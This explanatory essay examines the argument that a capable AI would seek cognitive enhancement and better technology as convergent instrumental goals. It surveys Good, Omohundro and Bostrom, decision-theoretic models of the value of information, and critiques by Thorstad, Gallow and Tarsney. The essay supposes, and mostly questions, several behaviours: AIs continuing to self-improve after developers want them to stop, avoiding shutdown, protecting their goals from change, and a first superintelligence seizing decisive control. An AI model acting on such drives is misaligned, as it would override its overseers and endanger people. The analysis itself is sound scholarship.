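# Cognitive enhancement and technological perfection as instrumental goals of a self-improving AI

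## What does it mean for an AI to seek better thinking and better technology?

According to an influential argument, a capable artificial intelligence would have reason to pursue cognitive enhancement and technological perfection almost regardless of its other goals. Cognitive enhancement means improving its own reasoning, knowledge or decisions. Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn what it has into what it values, for instance through faster software or better manufacturing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the two goals these names in 2012, building on work by Steve Omohundro, whose company was trying to write software that could improve itself. The older idea behind both is that a machine good enough at designing machines could start a runaway series of improvements.

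The argument depends on a distinction between final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. Someone might learn to drive in order to visit a sister who lives two hours away. Seeing the sister is the final goal and learning to drive is instrumental, so the person would have much less reason to learn if the sister moved in next door. Omohundro's usual AI example, which he used in a 2008 conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess robot whose only final goal is to win games. Faster software is an instrumental goal for this robot, even though nobody has told it to care about speed, because it will win more often if it can examine more positions in the same time.

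Some instrumental goals help with many final goals in many situations. Money, for example, helps people whether they want to collect stamps or fight malaria. Such goals are called convergent instrumental goals because agents with very different aims converge on them.

Words such as "goal" and "want" need not imply that a machine has an inner life. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) allows readers to take such language as metaphor. The argument requires only that a system act as if it had goals and reasons, and a system that can carry out long, complex plans to maximize its objective will do so.

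### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded from this that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

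He thought humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early, so he was not warning against it. He also thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Omohundro's talks leave out that condition when they quote the passage, while Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) keeps it.

Good argued that the machine *could* design a better one. He did not need to settle whether it would do so unasked, since its owners could ask it to. The step from "could design better machines" to "explosion" is weaker than his "unquestionably" suggests. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the process runs short of an essential input.

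In a September 2007 speech, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro explained why an AI would seek better thinking and better technology. He described rational agents as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". Utility is a numerical score for how desirable the agent finds an outcome, and the resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). An agent can raise its score by using its resources more efficiently, avoiding its own destruction, getting more resources, or finding new ways to reach its ends. Omohundro called these four tendencies efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. In his account, efficiency would lead a system to improve its algorithms, compress its data, and eventually rebuild its hardware with atomic precision.

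A few months later, Omohundro (2008) rearranged the list in *The basic AI drives*. It now began with drives to model one's own operation and to improve oneself, followed by drives to state one's goals clearly as a utility function, to behave as a rational economic agent, to protect the utility function from tampering, to protect oneself, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He expected these drives in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition allows for exceptions, as he had in the 2007 talk, where he granted that an agent whose final goal conflicts with a drive need not follow it, although it would lose something by holding back.

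Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis and gave five examples:

- self-preservation;
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals;
- cognitive enhancement;
- technological perfection;
- resource acquisition.

His thesis is that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. One can accept the claim about usefulness and still doubt the prediction about behavior. *AI prediction case study 5* draws a similar distinction in Omohundro's thesis, between the weak claim that a generic AI design could end up with these drives and the strong claim that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in Omohundro's paper for the weak claim.

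Bostrom called Omohundro's papers pioneering but disliked the word "drive", which Omohundro had chosen because he saw an analogy with human drives. Bostrom conceded that the word is short and evocative, but objected that it suggests a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He pointed out that nobody would say people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they care about.

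The choice of words matters because hunger persists even when eating is pointless, whereas a purely instrumental goal should disappear once it stops helping. On this account, an AI that sought to improve itself only for instrumental reasons would stop when further improvement no longer served its ends.

### What the two goals cover

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out which means lead to which ends. Cognitive enhancement is an improvement in that skill, or in rationality more broadly, and he expects agents to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. But an agent with no interest in understanding for its own sake would have no reason to seek knowledge that never changes what it does.

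At its simplest, technological perfection is the search for "more efficient ways of transforming some given set of inputs into valued outputs". "Perfection" is slightly misleading, since Bostrom does not suppose that every agent will want the best technology physics allows. Better technology has drawbacks, and what counts as "better" depends on whose values we judge it by. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but the Luddite handloom weavers, who foresaw that the looms would make their skills worthless, may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them. Bostrom says the goal is convergent only if we judge a technology within its social setting and by the particular agent's final values.

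The two goals overlap. Bostrom's first example of technological perfection is a software agent that values more efficient algorithms because they let its mind run faster on the same hardware. This is also cognitive enhancement, because an agent that thinks faster can compare more plans before it has to act, and so makes better decisions. The line is easier to draw for people, whose brains are separate from their tools, than for a software agent, whose mind is itself a piece of engineering. Some improvements still serve only one goal. Correcting a mistaken belief about the weather improves an agent's cognition but not its technology, and finding a cheaper way to make steel improves only its technology.

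An agent can become more capable in four main ways. It can make better decisions with the machinery it already has, by gathering more relevant information or reasoning more carefully. It can find better algorithms, which reach the same result with less computation or a better result with the same amount. It can run on better hardware, with chips that are faster, more numerous or more energy-efficient. And it can improve its physical engineering, so that it can build more kinds of things more quickly, more reliably and from cheaper materials. Progress in one area can help the others, since better chips need better manufacturing and better algorithms can help design both.

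In a November 2007 talk, Omohundro predicted that whichever came first, advanced AI or self-replicating nanotechnology, would bring about the other within a few years. The talk appears in his archive alongside *The Basic AI Drives* (2007).

### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Takeoff is the transition from AI at roughly the human level to AI far beyond it, and its speed is measured by how long the transition takes. "Far beyond" has no fixed meaning. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that it could mean a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects his wording along with many others.

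Paul Christiano proposed measuring the speed of AI takeoff by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and otherwise it is fast. Even a slow takeoff would be a startling acceleration from the doubling time of about 15 years that Robin Hanson gave for the world economy in 2008.

Recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system helps make the next, is the process people most often expect to drive a takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the term and may have coined it. In 2007 he wrote of a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. The process doesn't require a lone program rewriting its own code, although people still often picture it that way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests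 and computing infrastructure, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains.

People disagree about how strong the loop must be. METR, which assesses risks from advanced AI, found in 2026 that people were using the term in three incompatible ways.

In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement happens whenever a model's capabilities help make better models. An engineer who asks a chatbot to debug the code that trains the next chatbot has already started it. The problem with this definition, as Cunningham and colleagues remark, is that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity would qualify; blacksmiths, for example, use hammers to make hammers.

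In a stricter sense, an "intelligence explosion" requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Under exponential growth, a quantity doubles at fixed intervals, say every 12 months. Growth is faster than exponential if the intervals shrink. If they halve each time, to 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 24 months. No physical process could complete that series, but one could follow its early part. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for models in which capability goes to infinity in finite time, a much more exact meaning than Good's.

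METR places Nathan Lambert in this stricter camp. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he sets three conditions: models keep producing further models, each generation brings bigger improvements than the last, and the loop does not lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to prevent all three, and calls what is left "lossy" self-improvement.

Others define the term by autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, applies it to an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Clark has since accepted a looser definition. Cunningham quotes him distinguishing this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' own productivity speeds up and the speedup compounds.

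A company can meet the strict definition based on autonomy without meeting the one based on accelerating progress, and vice versa. If people still chose every experiment but each new model shortened the work on the next by more than the one before, growth could be faster than exponential with little or no autonomy. A fully autonomous company with no human researchers could still slow down if the easy discoveries had run out and each successor took longer to build than the last. Forecasters who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is near may therefore be making different predictions, or may only be defining the term differently.

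Researchers have tried to avoid this confusion in two ways. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires that a system help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources and information, and that such gains continue along a sequence of systems. Cunningham and colleagues drop the term from their models and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning whether AI systems alone are enough to keep progress in AI speeding up, with no growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs.

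### An AI's motive and its developers' motive

None of these definitions specifies the AI's goal. Omohundro's chess robot would rewrite its software without being asked, because faster software wins more games. By contrast, a coding agent at an AI company, where such agents now write much of the code, improves AI because its developers assigned it the job. Anthropic says that in its own engineering, humans supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

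Even full autonomy does not imply that an AI has its own motive to improve itself. TechRadar quotes Clark's prediction to the news site Axios that, by the end of 2028, there will more likely than not be an AI system that people can tell to "Make a better version of yourself" and that will then do so by itself. Such a system would meet the most demanding definition based on autonomy, but it would still be acting on a person's request.

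A rough way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the developers withdraw their request for improvement. If the AI stops improving itself, the motive was the developers'. If it continues because greater capability helps with some other goal, it has the instrumental goal that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Some cases are mixed. A system asked only to prove theorems might decide to speed up its own reasoning to do so, in which case people chose the final goal but the system arrived at the improvement itself.

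Whether an AI seeks improvement for its own reasons or because people told it to affects what counts as evidence. AI systems doing AI research do not confirm Omohundro's thesis when they are following people's instructions. Refuting the thesis would not rule out a fast takeoff either, because developers have their own commercial and scientific reasons to keep asking for better models. The difference would be clearest when people wanted to stop. A system that was only following instructions should stop when the instructions did, whereas Omohundro expected a system with its own reason to improve to treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

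## Why would improvement help with almost any goal, and when is it not worth the cost?

An AI has its own reason to improve only if improvement would help it achieve its final goal. The simplest case is learning something before making a decision. In 1967, two years after he described the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good proved that an ideal decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. An ideal decision-maker updates its beliefs correctly and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities the action might bring, weighted by how likely the decision-maker thinks each one is.

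### What free information is worth

Suppose an agent owns land that it thinks has a 50% chance of containing oil. Drilling pays 100 if there is oil and nothing if there isn't. Renting the land to a farmer pays 60 for certain. Without more information, drilling is worth 50 on average, so the agent rents out the land.

The agent now gets a free survey that is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is oil. Half the time the result is favorable. The chance of oil is then 80%, so drilling is worth 80 and the agent drills. Otherwise the chance of oil is 20%, drilling is worth only 20, and the agent rents for 60. The agent gets 70 on average, so the survey is worth 10. A perfect survey would raise the average to 80.

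If the farmer paid 90, the 80% survey would be worth nothing. Drilling would still be worth only 80 after a favorable result, so the agent would rent to the farmer either way. Information has value for a decision only if it might change what the agent does.

Even useful information sometimes does harm. With rent at 60, there is a one in ten chance that the survey wrongly indicates oil and an agent that would have earned 60 earns nothing. Pettigrew (2024) stresses in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that true evidence can mislead in this way. Good proved only that the agent should expect, by its own estimate of the chances, to do at least as well on average as it would without the information.

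The proof rests on the fact that an agent that has seen the evidence can still do whatever it would have done without it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the steps. For each action j and each survey result k, multiply the probability of the result by the action's expected utility given that result, and call the product f(j, k). An agent that looks first can pick the best action for each result separately, while an agent that doesn't look must pick one action to cover all of them. Picking separately can never give a lower total:

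Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

With rent at 60, the left side is 70, the sum of 40 from drilling after a favorable result and 30 from renting after an unfavorable one. The right side is 60, the larger of the totals for always drilling (40 + 10 = 50) and always renting (30 + 30 = 60).

Before Good, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Torsell found a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

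Good's result compares having some evidence with having none. The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of evidence is better than another for everybody, in work that includes *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). For example, reversing the perfect oil survey's answer at random 20% of the time produces the 80% survey, so the 80% survey is a noisy version of the perfect one. According to Blackwell's theorem, as stated in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), every ideal decision-maker will like a source at least as much as a noisy version of it, whatever the decision-maker already believes or wants.

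This is about as close as decision theory comes to proving that something is a convergent instrumental goal. But "at least as much" allows for indifference, and many sources of information are not noisy versions of each other. For example, an agent that wants to drill for oil will prefer an oil survey to a soil test, while one that wants to farm will prefer the soil test. So agents with different goals have a shared reason to want a better version of the same information, but may have no shared reason to gather the same information.

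The theorems also depend on several assumptions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three that Good's theorem needs, including that the agent's choice of action does not affect which state of the world it is in. Pettigrew explains that the theorem fails under evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible decision rules, it also fails for agents whose beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities.

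For an AI, the most doubtful assumption may be that it learns from evidence correctly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) discusses agents that overreact, moving their beliefs further than the evidence warrants. Suppose the rent is 90 and the agent mistakes the 80% survey for a 95% one. It will drill after a favorable result, expecting 95 but getting 80 on average. Over all results it averages 85, which is 5 less than the 90 it would have had by ignoring the free survey.

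### From information to thinking

Good's ideal agent has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. It would gain nothing from thinking harder or from a faster computer, so his theorem alone gives no reason to improve one's reasoning. But the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing takes computation, which takes time, so perfectly rational agents cannot exist outside trivial environments. A chess program may be guaranteed to find the right move eventually but take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

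Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, give an example of what the usual calculation misses. A safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1 million. The combination is 40 binary digits long, and the agent has a chance to learn the first 20. At one attempt per second, knowing those digits would cut the time needed to try every remaining combination from almost 35,000 years to about 12 days, so anyone trying to open the safe would pay for them. The usual calculation gives them no value because they don't change the agent's beliefs about the secret number. Once the calculation includes the work of computing, both the digits and a more powerful computer have a positive value.

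Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how an agent should decide whether to keep thinking by treating each computation as an action with a cost. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the value of a computation is how much the agent expects it and any further thinking that follows to improve its decision, minus the cost of all that thinking. The agent should continue as long as some computation has a positive value, then act.

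Suppose the landowner replaces the survey with an equally accurate computer simulation. With rent at 60, the simulation improves the decision by 10, so it is worth running at a cost of 4 but not 12.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved in *Selecting Computations* that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. Perfect information is worth 20 to the landowner, so if each simulation costs 2, the best policy runs at most 10 on average. If faster hardware cut the cost to 0.2, the limit would rise to 100. In particular cases, a series of conflicting results can justify running many more simulations than the average.

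An agent that judges computations one at a time may stop too soon because, as Hay and colleagues note, it often takes more than one to change a decision. With rent at 90, a single simulation that is 80% accurate does not raise the average payoff. But if two independent simulations both point to oil, the chance of oil rises to 94% and drilling beats renting, so running both raises the average payoff by 1.4. An agent could undervalue self-improvement in the same way if it considered each small upgrade separately.

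Deciding what to think about also takes time. Good used the term "type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian object that finding the ideal amount of deliberation is often harder than the original problem. They prefer to compare whole programs, and call a program "bounded-optimal" if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. By that standard, an agent could have plenty of room to improve without new hardware.

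Even rough methods of choosing what to think about can help. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes a program for the board game Othello that estimated which lines of play were most worth examining. It soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions, even though both programs scored positions the same way.

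Language models can be bad at deciding where to use limited reasoning. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families exams of 5, 10 or 20 math questions. Each question showed how many points it was worth, and each exam had a single limit on total reasoning. The models mostly took the questions in the order they appeared and largely ignored the points. The five models the researchers ran on their own machines made a serious attempt at only 40% of the questions on the 20-question exams, compared with 80% on the 5-question exams. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but still did not favor the questions worth more.

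More thinking can even make an answer worse. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that long reasoning was associated with models abandoning answers they had already got right. A model that does this violates the assumptions of Good's theorem, much as the overreacting landowner does. It might gain more from learning when to stop than from having extra time to think.

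### From thinking to technology

Better technology helps for a similar reason. An agent with a machine that makes 200 paperclips from the wire that used to make 100 can double its output, or make the same number and have wire left over. If the machine is free, the agent can still do everything it could do before, because it can leave the machine unused. A more efficient process is therefore useful to agents with very different goals, provided they need what it makes.

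However, adopting better technology usually takes resources. Bostrom includes those needed to obtain it, learn to use it, and integrate it with the technology the agent already has. Adopting it also takes time that the agent could have spent on other work.

### How long to improve before starting work

A simple model illustrates this last cost. An agent has a deadline T months away and wants to produce as much as possible before then. It spends the first t months improving and produces nothing. During that time its productivity, which starts at 1 unit of output per month, grows at a steady rate g. It then stops improving and works at its new productivity for the remaining T − t months. Its total output is

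(T − t)e^(gt)

One more month of improvement raises productivity for all the months that remain, but it also uses up one of those months. For a small extra amount of time, the gain outweighs the loss as long as g(T − t) is greater than 1. Calculus gives the same answer: the derivative of output with respect to t is e^(gt)[g(T − t) − 1], which is zero when

t = T − 1/g

So the agent should keep the last 1/g months for work, however far away the deadline is. If the deadline is less than 1/g months away, it should start work immediately.

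Suppose productivity doubles every 6 months. Then g is about 0.116 per month and 1/g is about 8.7 months. The best plan depends heavily on the deadline:

| Months until deadline | Months spent improving | Output compared with starting work at once |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | the same |
| 12 | 3.3 | 1.06 times |
| 36 | 27.3 | 5.7 times |
| 60 | 51.3 | 54 times |

With a year to go, the agent gains only 6% by improving first, and a small unexpected delay could erase that gain. With three years, it should spend about three-quarters of its time improving. Improving for longer than that would reduce its output. If it improved for 34 of the 36 months, it would produce only 2.8 times as much as if it had started work at once, and if it improved for all 36, it would produce nothing.

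The result is different for an agent that wants to finish a fixed amount of work as soon as possible. Let Q be the amount of work, measured in months at the agent's starting productivity. If the agent improves for t months, it finishes after t + Qe^(−gt) months. That total is smallest when

t = ln(gQ)/g

or when t = 0, if gQ is 1 or less. With the same doubling time and 36 months of work to do, the agent should improve for about 12 months. It will then need 8.7 months to do the work and will finish in month 21. Ten times as much work would justify only about 32 months of improvement. So a limited goal can still give an agent a reason to improve, but the reason runs out much sooner.

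A goal that looks limited may not be, though. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep checking that there are 32, because each check makes it slightly more certain and no other action would serve its goal better. If improving itself made the checks more reliable, it would have a reason to keep improving too.

The model's most important assumption is steady growth. If productivity doubled only every two years, an agent with a 36-month deadline should spend about six weeks improving, and it would gain almost nothing. If growth slowed along the way, the agent should stop improving once the time left fell below the current value of 1/g. The model also implies, absurdly, that an agent with no deadline would keep improving forever and never start work. In reality it would run out of improvements, or something would interrupt it.

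The model's other assumptions bias its result in different directions. It assumes that output is equally valuable whenever it arrives, but an agent that wanted results sooner would start work sooner. It also leaves out the cost of the materials and computing power needed for improvement. On the other side, it assumes that the agent cannot improve while working, although people often learn on the job and a software agent might run one copy to work and another to do research. Finally, it assumes that the agent keeps its original goal, which leaves out the risk that improvement would change that goal.

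### When an agent might do without improvement

Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent might not bother with an improvement, or might actively avoid it, including one that involves inconsistent beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. It would pay 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it rains, and 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it doesn't. A bookmaker could sell it both tickets for 120 and pay out only 100, making a certain profit of 20. Philosophers use such examples, called Dutch books, to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability. But an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, may lose very little, so it could reasonably decide that finding and fixing every inconsistency would take too much effort.

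An agent may also need little intelligence of its own if it can get reliable advice. People outsource thinking all the time, and this is one reason they are building AI, according to a summary of Bostrom's argument by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. An AI with a difficult theorem to prove might find it easiest to ask a better mathematician.

The same summary compares convergent instrumental goals to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight, for example, helps in nearly every environment, so many lineages have evolved it separately. Bostrom gives a counterexample from biology. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, for which it now has less use.

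Ignorance is sometimes an advantage. Robbers have less reason to threaten a shop clerk if they know the clerk doesn't know how to open the safe. Learning the combination could harm the clerk even if it took no effort. Good's theorem does not cover this case because, as Bostrom notes, the standard model assumes that other agents cannot see what the decision-maker knows. Ignorance can also help an agent make a believable promise or please someone who prefers it not to know. And an agent could have a final goal of not knowing something.

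Other people's reactions matter for technology as well. The hand-loom weavers stood to lose from the existence of the mechanized loom whether or not they adopted it, because their competitors would have used it.

Even an agent with no competitors might leave a technology undeveloped. Bostrom considers a *singleton*, a single decision-maker with no serious rivals that can set policy for the whole world, and gives five reasons why it might do so:

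- It expects to have no use for the technology.
- The technology would cost more to develop than it is worth, perhaps because the singleton cares little about benefits in the distant future.
- One of its final goals forbids that kind of research.
- It is not sure that it will remain stable, so it avoids technologies that would help rebels or make its collapse more dangerous, such as an easy way to produce weapons of mass destruction.
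- It has made a binding commitment not to develop the technology and must keep to it even when that becomes inconvenient.

A singleton would also lack one common reason to develop technology, the fear that a rival will get it first. But most of these reasons for holding back apply only to particular technologies, leaving many others worth having. Bostrom still thinks a singleton would have reason to perfect whatever helped it shape the world to its liking, probably including self-copying spacecraft and much better manufacturing methods.

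With so many exceptions, the thesis could become the trivial claim that agents have reason to seek the improvements that are worth seeking. The further claim that improvement is often very valuable gives the thesis substance. The deadline model suggests that this is likely when improvement is fast, the agent has plenty of time, and much more output would still further its goal. An AI with a short task and a modest target may have no reason to improve.

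### The first superintelligence

Bostrom thinks cognitive enhancement would be most valuable to an agent in a position to become the first superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, enough to shape the future of Earth and the resources of space as it preferred. Bostrom argues that a rational agent in this position would value cognitive enhancement very highly if its final goals were also fairly unbounded, so that it could always use more resources.

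So much would depend on being first that an agent could sacrifice a great deal for a small improvement. Suppose it values a future it controls at 1,000,000 and everything it could achieve otherwise at 100. Raising its chance of control by one percentage point would then be worth about 10,000, or a hundred times as much as everything it could achieve without control.

The agent would also have less reason to stop improving. In the deadline model, it stops 8.7 months early to leave time for work. But if the most capable agent at the deadline wins control of everything afterwards, it can do the work then, and should keep improving until the deadline. Even with a 6-month deadline, which made improvement pointless before, the agent would now have a reason to improve quickly.

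The argument applies only if being first would bring control. Bostrom says "potentially", and he admits that nobody fully understands how the presence of other superintelligent agents would change an agent's instrumental reasons. Much would depend on the size of the lead. If productivity doubled every 6 months, an AI one month ahead of its closest rival would be only 12% more productive, which doesn't seem like enough to take over the world. An AI two years ahead would be 16 times as productive.

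## Does its usefulness show that an AI would pursue improvement?

An agent does not pursue everything that would help it. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
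- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity.

In his thesis, Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization with the word "implying". The philosopher Thorstad is mainly concerned with power, but the same three claims apply to cognitive enhancement and better technology. The deadline model supports Goal Realization for both, at least when improvement is fast and the agent has plenty of time. It gives less support to Goal Pursuit and almost none to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

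### Costs, risks and other goals

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that something can be valuable to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire, for example, would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one. Suppose an upgrade would add 50 units to an AI's output, but the attempt has only a 10% chance of working and would reduce output by 8 units. The AI would gain 5 units on average, less than the 8 it would lose, so it should not try. Gallow also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to enhance its mind would delay the milk.

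Some people reply that improvement would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that the drawbacks are small without knowing what the agent wants. This seems too strong, because time and computing power are useful for most goals, so an upgrade that uses less of them has smaller drawbacks for most agents.

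Thorstad's main objection to Goal Pursuit is that agents have more than one goal. He has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Yet he says he very much hopes to be paid every month. An AI with similar scruples might refuse to steal computing power but still rewrite its own slow code. So having several goals limits how an AI would improve itself more than whether it would. It could even strengthen the reason to improve, since one upgrade might serve every goal.

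### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow asks what we should expect from an AI if we know nothing about its desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, according to how much she wants it. The numbers are random and independent of one another. Each has the same expected value and is as likely to be above it as below it by any given amount.

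Gallow proves that, for any two actions, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. Her preference depends on the difference between their expected utilities, which is a weighted sum of her randomly assigned utilities and is as likely to be positive as negative. So if her only options are one plan that includes an upgrade and one that doesn't, she is equally likely to prefer either.

When Sia has more options, or makes several choices in a row, three biases appear. One is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action leads to a known outcome, and two others each lead to a coin flip between two outcomes. If Sia values outcomes at random, a coin flip is less likely to be her best option, because its value is the average of two random values and tends to be middling. If those values follow a bell curve, she has a 37% chance of liking the certain action best and a 32% chance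 for each coin flip. Gallow suspects that this bias counts slightly against cognitive enhancement, because Sia cannot predict what she would choose with a better mind.

In many decisions, Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires and towards choices that lead to further choices. For example, if she can take only one of ten prizes, and a different one is offered each day, there is a one in ten chance that the first is her favorite, so she is 90% likely to wait. Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement or better technology.

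Gallow's results depend heavily on letting Sia care as much about how an outcome comes about as about the outcome itself. Suppose she can make product A or B as she is, and A, B or C if she upgrades herself. If she cares only about the product, she never has a reason to refuse a free upgrade, and one time in three she needs it because C is her favorite. But Gallow's model treats "A with the upgrade" and "A without it" as separate outcomes with unrelated values. Sia then has five possible outcomes, three of which involve the upgrade. If their values all come from the same distribution, she upgrades 60% of the time and prefers not to the other 40%.

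Gallow defends this assumption by arguing that real agents can care about what they do along the way. For example, an AI that loves calculating the digits of π might not want to take a break. But the assumption removes much of what makes something a goal. If we knew that Sia loved one world with a million paperclips, we still wouldn't know whether she liked another with a million and one. An AI that wanted paperclips would surely want them in both. Gallow's argument is a good reason not to predict self-improvement from intelligence alone, but it applies less well to an AI with a recognizable goal.

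### Improvement as a form of power

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the convergence thesis and counts information and cognitive enhancement as forms of power. On his definition, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. For example, an agent that can make a coin land heads with any probability from 10% to 90% has more power than one limited to 40% to 60%.

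Like Gallow, Tarsney considers agents with random goals, but his agents care only about final outcomes. As in Good's theorem, an agent can ignore what it learns, so gaining information, or extracting more from the information it has, removes none of its options and may add some. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position with strictly more options than one with fewer. In the example with three products, such an agent would upgrade two-thirds of the time if it flipped a coin whenever it was indifferent.

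He proves a stronger result for improvements that widen an agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. A random agent is practically certain to want such an improvement and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

But most improvements add some options and remove others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

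His proof adapts easily to a choice between two upgrades. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first upgrade would let an AI rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second would let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. An AI that likes nine outcomes and dislikes the tenth should choose the first upgrade, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second gives it a 92% chance of one. An AI that wants only one of the ten should choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Nobody can say which upgrade an AI is more likely to choose without knowing more about its goals.

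Tarsney also assumes that agents maximize expected utility and are certain that their goals will not change. His model does not cover an AI that thinks an upgrade might change its goals.

### What the theorem about options proves

The best-known mathematical argument for convergence is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. As Thorstad explains it, the theorem concerns an agent that moves between a fixed set of states, each of which gives a reward. If one choice opens up at least as many possibilities as another, in a precise sense, then it is the better choice under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the other is.

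Suppose an agent must choose between a dead end, where it would stay forever, and a room with three places, any of which it can settle in. The agent is so patient that only the reward where it settles matters. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four places in 24 ways. The dead end has the highest reward in 6 of them, so the room is the better choice in the other 18, or three-quarters. Since shutdown is often modeled as a dead end, Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal agents would tend to avoid it.

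The theorem does not directly show that an agent would want to improve itself, because it describes agents that already choose perfectly and so, like Good's ideal agent, have nothing to gain from thinking better. We could treat self-improvement as a move to a state with more options, but that assumes part of what needs proving. An upgrade that got the agent to the same states faster might not count as adding options.

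Thorstad also objects to counting rearrangements. He imagines replacing the dead end with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland and never leave. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then we can predict little about what it will do from the number of states. Likewise, an upgrade that opened up a million possibilities would not tempt an AI that cared about none of them.

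### Reasoning from the goals that AIs have

The share of possible goals that favor self-improvement is not the chance that a trained AI will seek it, because developers do not choose an AI's goals by shuffling rewards. Thorstad makes the point with an analogy. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also have blackmailed or murdered her, but the number of terrible options does not mean he wants to help only by luck.

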